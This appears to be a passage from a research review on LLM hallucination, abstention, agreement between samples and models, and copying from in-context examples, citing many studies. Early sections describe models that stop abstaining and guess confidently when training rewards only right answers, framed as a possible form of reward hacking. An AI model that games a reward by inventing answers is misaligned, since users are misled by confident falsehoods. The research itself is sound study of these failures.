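The arithmetic is undisputed, but it doesn't show how much grading contributes to hallucination in real models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a fact the model can't retrieve and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them empirically. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing earns some points on average. On an open question, such as someone's birthday, a blind guess is so rarely right that it gains almost nothing.

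Training experiments provide more direct evidence. In *KARL* (2026), models rewarded only for right answers soon stopped abstaining, while their accuracy rose. When the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstention rose rapidly and accuracy fell. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gave full marks for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA benchmark, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. A model could have earned full marks by never answering, but a term in the training that kept it close to its original behaviour probably prevented that.

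Rewards can clearly control how often a model guesses. The influence of public leaderboards is harder to establish, because developers set their own training rewards and don't have to copy any benchmark's scoring.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues tried their proposal on four frontier models in February 2026. The models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

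Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It can't catch an invented answer that the model gives both times. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the model lower with the safeguard than without it.

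Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon then showed the models one of their own answers and the probability that it was right, so they only had to compare that probability with t. The threshold still barely affected whether they abstained. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than any estimate of the chance of being right.

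### Familiar names and the default refusal

The network nevertheless contains signs of whether the model can recall facts about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found them with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. At the last token of the name, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a "known" feature, while the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine" activated an "unknown" one.

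To test whether these features affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues altered them in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost every question. When they changed the weights so that the network could no longer produce that feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly but led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

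The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also added vectors about twice as long as the model's own vectors at that point, so the features may have less effect in ordinary use.

The features also affect how later layers retrieve facts from the name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name, even for a known entity, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Asking the model directly is less informative, because the smaller Gemma leaned towards "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, even for entities it did not know.

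Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names and known answers suppress it. The model correctly named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

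Such a mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer instead. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The same could happen with SET, because the name would be familiar to most models but their weights might not hold the rules of an unusual variant.

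### "Unsure" when the answer ranks high

A model can also decline a question even when the right answer is among its most probable replies. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) told nine open models to say "unsure" if they didn't know an answer, then looked at the other tokens with high scores. The right answer, or part of it, was often in second or third place. For questions about the most popular entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B had a match among its top five tokens 48.3% of the time and among its top hundred 90.5%.

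These figures are too high, because a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer. By that rule "hard" matches "Boardwalk", and some such matches will turn up by chance among a hundred tokens.

In a stricter test, Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the best remaining candidate and let the model continue from there. On the same DBpedia questions, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% and Llama 3 8B's from 9.8% to 13.6%, while Mistral 7B's hardly changed. Evidently, some of the "unsure" replies were to questions the models could have answered correctly. But the comparison doesn't count any wrong answers that replaced "unsure".

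In the later SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini answered a further 62% of the questions when the prompt told it always to guess. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so most of its abstentions had been sensible. A tester who wants to find as much stored knowledge as possible may still have good reason to rule out "I don't know", if the test can separate the extra facts from the far more numerous bad guesses.

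### Error and abstention rates in 2026

The February 2026 results of Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA, without a scoring rule in the prompt, work out as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

A hallucination rate can be a share of all questions or only of those the model failed to answer correctly. By the first measure, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly equal, at 28% and 30%. By the second, Gemini's rate was close to 100% and Claude's was just under half. Gemini had more of the facts, but it almost always gave a wrong answer when it lacked one.

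*AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of difficult factual questions from several fields, uses the second definition. Its main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By late 2026, scores had reached 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

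Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Together with its index of 46, this implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong and about 10% were abstentions or partly right answers. So even this model gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

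## Fixed answers and what agreement proves

A common check for guessing is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. This catches guesses that vary, such as the three wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday, but misses a wrong answer that the model returns every time. How often an answer recurs depends on the probability the model assigns to it, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

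### How often two answers match

Suppose a model asked for the third colour in SET gives "green" a probability of 0.60, "red" 0.25 and "purple" 0.15. Two independent samples match if both are green, both are red or both are purple, which happens with a probability of

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

or 44.5% of the time. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every score before the softmax, which has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The probabilities become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, and two samples now match 68% of the time. The chance that eight samples in a row are all "green" rises from under 2% to about 18%.

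The weights are the same at both temperatures, so the extra agreement is not new evidence about what they store. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether "green" is correct.

A model that gives the same answer each time to one prompt may change it when the wording changes, and other models may repeat a different answer. Requests for random numbers show this well because they have no right answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of its replies. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. The most common answers from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Models agree more on shorter ranges. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the most common choice between 1 and 10 was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition.

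### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known claim that models agree with one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models, at a temperature of 1. They then used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

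In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models seemed to produce just two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

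Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute both the example and the original study's measure of similarity. They had a language model label what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of their own 750 responses and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses shared by the original researchers. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the shared responses. The responses therefore had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, which is arguably more repetitive than two equal groups would be. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it a poor example of how models usually behave.

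Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline matters more. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference point. Any two answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

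The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and people may well choose the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other work confirms that embeddings measure similarity in meaning imprecisely. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to judge how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning. The embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with these judgments, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on most of the measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike. Repetition within a model can therefore increase without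 an increase in agreement between models.

### One-word answers and human answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches, which avoided the need for embeddings. Between July and early October 2026, the study put 96 requests to 105 models, usually eight times each. A typical request was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and 95% of the answers were oak. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

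Models that didn't give the favourite answer tended to agree on the next one. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. The favourites aren't simply the most common words, since "serendipity" ranked only 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words the models picked.

Parikh could compare the models with a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004 in 20 categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. With one vote per model, an average of 75% of models gave the top answer, compared with 34% of students. The tasks differed because the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first. But the students were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers.

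The census covers only short answers in English. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared full-length responses from 23 open-weight models with human answers in 13 languages. They used 390 prompts, each with about three human answers. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

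These scores again come from embeddings, but this time the people and the models answered the same prompts. Basque was the one language in which people's answers resembled each other more than the models' did by this measure. Some small models wrote incoherent Basque, which makes their answers look more varied than they are. The researchers also measured how many four-character sequences the texts shared, which needs no embedding model. One model's responses again overlapped more than different people's answers did (0.275 versus 0.133), and the gap appeared in all 13 languages. They did not use this second measure to compare different models.

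The evidence as a whole does not support the two-idea claim, or an effect as large as the first similarity scores implied. There is good evidence that one model, asked repeatedly, varies less than a group of people, and that models from different companies tend to give the same answers to simple naming questions. Asking three assistants such a question may therefore provide little more information than asking one of them three times.

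This doesn't mean that the models lack the alternatives. A model that always outputs "oak" can certainly name a birch. A fixed answer to an open question shows which item the model is most likely to give, but very little about what else it has stored.

### Where the favourites come from

The first training stage after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions and responses. Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The other models' most common answer made up 23% of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers after pretraining, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training.

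That result may not be evidence against pretraining, because the pretrained model may simply not have learned to answer on request. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the model gave to the half-dozen or so most popular answers in each category. It already ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning didn't increase that share, but it made the favourite more probable.

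Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change a model's favourites by fine-tuning a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, the model used that comparison in 48 to 92% of its later answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still wrote about rivers in 48% of cases. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only after the researchers had put five to seven copies of it into the training data.

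They also brought out the favourites without fine-tuning. When they began the text with "Sure! Happy to help.", the pretrained Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its responses. Without that opening, its comparisons varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which fine-tuning settles on a distribution already present in the pretrained model and later training sharpens that distribution.

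But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, and after fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. The training data also matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed several versions of the smaller Olmo 3 7B. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of just two other models removed 62% of the variety in meaning across its answers. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples, kept 93% of that variety.

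Pretraining seems to supply most of a model's favourite answers, and later training determines how completely they replace the alternatives. The experiments that changed the training data used small models and few topics, so the two stages may contribute differently in the largest models.

### Agreement about things that don't exist

All the answers so far were at least acceptable. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also agree when a question has no true answer. They had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 academic subjects, and mark one of the four options as correct. One question was about which two particles take part in the nonexistent "Peterson interaction". Other models then answered the questions in a new session, with the options shuffled.

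The models matched the marked option on 54% of the questions they chose to answer, compared with 25% expected from blind guessing. In a second version, the question writer first wrote a paragraph about the invented concept and based the question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, yet their score rose to 86%.

Part of this agreement comes from clues in the options. In the second version, the marked option was the longest of the four in more than half of most models' questions. Zhou and colleagues also tried 340 questions themselves and scored about 35% on the first version and 55% on the second. People can therefore use some of the clues, though the models clearly found more. When four GPT models answered without seeing the options, their answers still resembled the marked ones more than expected by chance.

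The question writers can't have copied most of these concepts from a shared source, because web searches for over 90% of them found nothing relevant. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that models train on largely the same text and extend it in similar ways. Some may also have trained on text written by other models. The older GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters but trained on far less text, scored close to chance. But pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did as well as their chat versions, so the effect doesn't require instruction training. These comparisons fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the models differ in many other ways.

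Whatever the cause, the models reached 86% agreement even though no fact supported their answers. If several models give the same rule for an obscure card game, they may have been trained on the same rule sheet or made the same natural guess from the game's name.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

When a question has an answer, agreement among a model's repeated answers is some evidence that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers to each question in every run. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and subject, but the correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.59.

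The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but this consistency brought little benefit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the shared answer was wrong. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% doesn't apply to them. But the problem may not go away with size. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, but as many or more that repeat in every sample.

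The same paper found that these repeated errors often differ from one model to another, so asking a second model can expose some of them. But different models' errors are not fully independent. In a smaller test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller Claude models.

### Whether skipping reasoning makes answers more fixed

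It would be natural to expect direct answers to be more repetitive, since the model has no opportunity to reconsider its first choice. The best-controlled comparison found the opposite for wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Each version answered 1,171 problems eight times. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, drawn at random, would be the same:

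C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer a appears. If a model gives five wrong answers, three with one value and two with another, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so the two averages come from different sets of problems. But the average also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

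Parikh's census supports the same conclusion. Of 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. Conventional here means close to the answers of other models, which isn't quite the same as how often a model repeats itself.

Other comparisons found little difference or the reverse. When Karouzos and colleagues blocked the reasoning of Olmo 3 models trained to use it, accuracy dropped on the harder tasks, but the variety of answers barely changed. When Ding had GPT-4.1 mini reason step by step, its agreement with itself went from 80% to 79% on the science questions and from 58% to 61% on the mathematics. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025), reasoning made answers to questions about medical images less consistent over three runs, by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL.

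Reasoning can also make correct answers more consistent, which is usually desirable. In the recall study by Calderon and colleagues, it did so for models trained to reason, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. But when the researchers only prompted Gemma 3 models to think step by step, correct answers became less consistent. *BrainBench* (2026) lists a reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 as its most consistent model.

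So direct answers are not, as a general rule, more fixed than answers that follow written reasoning. Written reasoning adds random choices, which can make answers differ, but it can also lead different runs to the same conclusion. To find out which effect is stronger in a given model, a tester has to run it with and without written reasoning, and should count repeated right answers and repeated wrong ones separately.

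### How to tell a default from a known fact

Repeating a question won't show whether the answer is a stored fact or a default, because both produce the same reply each time. If six questions are all about a red card and a purple one, six correct answers make blind guessing very unlikely but are no evidence against a model that always answers "green".

The tester has to vary the question instead. The table shows how well three habits would work when the model must choose the third colour from a list. The options appear in the order red, green, purple in every row except the second.

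| Question | Right answer | Always says "green" | Always picks the second option | Names a colour not on the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and purple cards | green | right | right | right |
| Same cards, options in the order green, purple, red | green | right | wrong | right |
| Same cards, question reworded | green | right | right | right |
| Red and green cards | purple | wrong | wrong | right |
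| Two purple cards | purple | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Reordering the options reveals any preference for a position in the list. Such preferences can be strong. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options in a test of this kind, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A model that has firmly stored a fact should give it under any wording with the same meaning, so rewording a question catches answers that depend on a particular phrase. In the one-word census, "Name a gemstone" produced "diamond" 30% of the time, but asking for "a precious stone" produced it 88% of the time in a smaller group of models. Passing this check proves little, because a strong default can also stay the same when the question is reworded. Jiang and colleagues found identical phrases in responses to paraphrased requests.

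The most informative change to a question alters the right answer and little else. A model that always says "green" is right for only three of the nine colour pairs in SET, however consistent it is on each. The same approach works for ordinary facts. To check whether a model infers Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name, a tester can ask about people with Swedish-sounding names who were born somewhere else.

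Testers should also record the temperature and check that it takes effect. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make a model's answers nearly identical, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

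## Copying from worked examples in the prompt

A model can answer a SET question correctly by copying from a worked example, without using the rule.

### How the network copies

Suppose the prompt is "Red and purple make green. Purple and purple make". The right continuation is "purple", but the word after the earlier "make" is "green".

The network can continue this pattern using two attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head draws information from some earlier tokens more than others. In an early layer, one head adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "green" now records that "make" came before it. In a later layer, a second head operates at the final "make" and draws on earlier tokens whose record matches "make". It copies information from "green" to the final position, which raises the score of "green" as the next token. Researchers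 call this second head an induction head.

None of this requires information about cards. It also takes only two layers, so copying is easy in a direct answer, whereas recalling a rule and then applying it may take many more. Copying also involves more than induction heads. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work on a head that suppresses copying and on separate routes for copying exact tokens and concepts.

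*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) was an early attempt to remove the tendency. One prompt pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, then asks about "Florida". The numbers are vowel counts, so the answer is 3. Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that appears among the example answers, here 1 or 2. They estimated how far each neuron shifted probability from the right answer to the example answers, then zeroed the weights of the neurons in one layer that shifted it most. They chose the neurons using only vowel counting, but removing them also improved accuracy on many other tasks.

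In three small, old models, most errors on three simple word tasks were copying errors, meaning wrong answers that appear in the prompt's examples. This definition overcounts copying when there are few possible answers. If the examples in a SET prompt include all three colours, every wrong colour counts as a copying error, even one the model picked at random.

### What a model can take from an example

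A model can copy more than the answer, and the studies below don't all measure the same thing.

| What the model copies | What happens in SET |
|---|---|
| Format | The examples end in a single colour word, so the model replies with one too |
| Label frequencies | Most examples end in "green", so the model favours "green" whatever the cards |
| Reasoning | An example argues that the third card has the missing colour, and the model repeats the argument for two purple cards |
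| The answer itself | The most similar example ends in "green", so the model answers "green" |

The tester usually wants the model to copy the format of the examples. The other kinds of copying can also produce right answers, but only when the new question happens to resemble the examples in the relevant way.

### Random labels that barely hurt

Much of the debate began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-3 and other models 16 examples of a task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and labelled the examples either correctly or at random. Across 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 5 percentage points or less. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

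Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the example sentences with text from an unrelated source, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words. The examples evidently helped by showing which labels to choose from and what kind of text to expect. Label frequencies also mattered a little, since randomly assigned labels did even less harm when they kept the proportions of the real ones.

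These models can't have relied much on copying the label of a similar example, or random labels would have hurt far more. The link between "wonderful" and "positive" must have come from the weights. The result therefore depends on the task being familiar. If the task were an invented card game with no stated rule, a model given random answers would have no way to work out the correct ones.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which larger models learned new mappings from altered labels, and in which the order of the examples substantially changed the predictions. Larger models may therefore follow example labels that smaller ones ignore.

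### A task where copying gives a different answer

Yang and colleagues wanted a task that no model could know from training and in which a copied answer would be visibly different from a correct one. Their prompts define endings for made-up words. In one, "big" adds -or, "small" adds -il, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations:

- small one gib = gib-il-um
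- small many vok = vok-il-nak
- big one zud = zud-or-um

The question is "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the last ending from the closest example, the one for "big one", gives "wug-or-um". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct))

If a model gives the copied answer a probability of 0.06 and the correct one 0.02, P(copy) is 0.75. Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size did not determine whether a model copied. The old Pythia model with 12 billion parameters did, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion applied the definitions.

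Yang and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one part of the prompt at a time to find out which part controlled the answer. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example had about twice the effect of blocking the requested value, "many". In the models that applied the definitions, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking the ending.

The same method, applied to copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in training, showed when the change happened. The requested value overtook the copied ending between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write out the missing form unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

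So a model may stop depending on the nearest example long before it can do the task. Stopping it from copying also doesn't enable it to do the task. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty that made ten copying heads almost stop attending to the closest ending, but the model still never produced the correct form. Models did learn to produce it when trained on documents that contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Removing copying neurons, as Ali and colleagues did, presumably helps only when the network could already find the right answer but copying interfered.

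### Complete solutions as examples

The examples so far ended in a word or a label. Many prompts also show the full reasoning, which gives the model more to imitate.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether good solutions in the prompt help models that already reason for themselves. For each problem in two difficult benchmarks, they retrieved the most similar solved problems and added them to the prompt, with reasoning written by the strong model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for all five models. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points, and three by 4 to 8.

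Wang and colleagues give an example of a model carrying a conclusion over from a solved problem to a new one. The solved problem is to find two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 with the smallest possible difference, and its reasoning splits the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The new problem uses the same digits but is about divisibility by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, which the researchers present as a misapplied shortcut.

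But if the new problem uses each digit once, the conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18. The model lacked this argument, and it also had to check that the last digit was even.

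Another of their cases is a clearer failure. The solved problem forbids certain adjacent pairs. The new problem forbids choosing three chairs in a row but allows two side by side. The model ruled out any two adjacent chairs.

Copying may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The retrieved AIME solutions averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and the length of the prompt could cause part of the drop. Testing equally long but unrelated text would help separate the two effects. However, there is some evidence that the examples interfere directly with the final answer. When the researchers let the model reason with an example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model answered, accuracy partly recovered but stayed lower than with no examples at all.

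A longer procedure raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 50% without examples to 60%. It has the model extract useful ideas from the solved problem, hides the original solution, and then adds rounds of self-correction. A majority vote among 32 attempts without examples scored 62%, so the extra computation may have mattered more than the examples.

### When examples mainly teach the format

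Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that examples had seemed to help with mathematics because of a scoring error. The prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, but a widely used scoring script took the last number in the response instead. A model without examples could therefore box the correct answer and still be marked wrong, while examples led it to end its response in a format the script could score correctly. Once the researchers corrected the script, prompts without examples did as well as or better than prompts with eight examples in most comparisons.

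They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" while keeping the faulty script. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions and fell further when they masked the solutions but left the phrase "So the answer is". When they masked everything, including that phrase, accuracy returned to about the level without examples, so much of the benefit had come from the answer's format.

With correct scoring, the Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected even when the researchers shuffled the words of the examples or masked half of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, but one of their own results complicates this. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, but only 91 of the errors were the same. The examples clearly affected individual answers, even though the total barely changed.

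Some weaker models, Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve significantly with examples, even with correct scoring. They probably could not produce suitable steps unaided and used the ones in the prompt.

### Correct examples that still mislead

Correct examples in a prompt can still lower a model's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 sentences labelled positive or negative. They then edited the sentences to change their sentiment, for instance from "I can say" to "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and corrected the labels to match. With all 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 100% to 56.9%. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, lowered it only to 85.6%. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 100% throughout.

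In the reverse experiment, Llama 2 7B labeled edited test sentences correctly 93.6% of the time without examples, but 48.0% of the time after 32 correct, unedited examples. With edited examples, its accuracy was 88.7%. A model that returns the label of the most similar-looking example would make errors of this kind. Consistent with this, small numbers of edited examples did less harm when their wording was less like the original.

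In the same paper, Qiu and colleagues found that examples improved models' results on ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, even when all eight examples had been altered. The researchers changed only the facts in the example questions, adding irrelevant ones and reordering the rest. If an example stated that Alice is a musician, the altered version might add that Bob is one too. The reasoning and the answer stayed the same and were still correct, so the result doesn't show that examples help even when they make no sense.

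| Model and difficulty | No examples | Intact examples | All examples altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medium | 57.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, medium | 74.3% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, medium | 89.0% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, hard | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

On easy puzzles, the alterations made almost no difference. On hard ones, Llama 3.1 70B kept about two thirds of its gain, while Llama 3.1 8B lost all of it. The altered examples still showed how to lay out a proof, and arguably also how to ignore irrelevant facts. Because they contained no faulty reasoning, this test can't show whether a model would copy it.

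### How much reasoning text comes from the prompt

Researchers can also look for copying in the text a model writes. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures it in seven reasoning models on arithmetic problems whose relevant numbers are scattered through 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of text. The overlap rate is the share of short token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt. A 12-token reasoning text contains 10 three-token sequences, so if four of them occur in the prompt, the overlap rate is 40%.

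For three-token sequences, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates, rising from 20.0% at 8,000 tokens to 29.7% at 64,000. Qwen3.5-Plus rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. Some of that increase could be due to chance, since a longer prompt contains more phrases to match, but ten-token sequences rarely match by chance. At the longest setting, 52.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-token sequences came from the prompt.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong more often when its output overlapped more with the prompt. When less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in its output also appeared in the prompt, it was right 55 to 64% of the time. Above 40%, its accuracy dropped to 11%, and then to zero as the overlap increased. The pattern also held among problems that needed the same number of steps.

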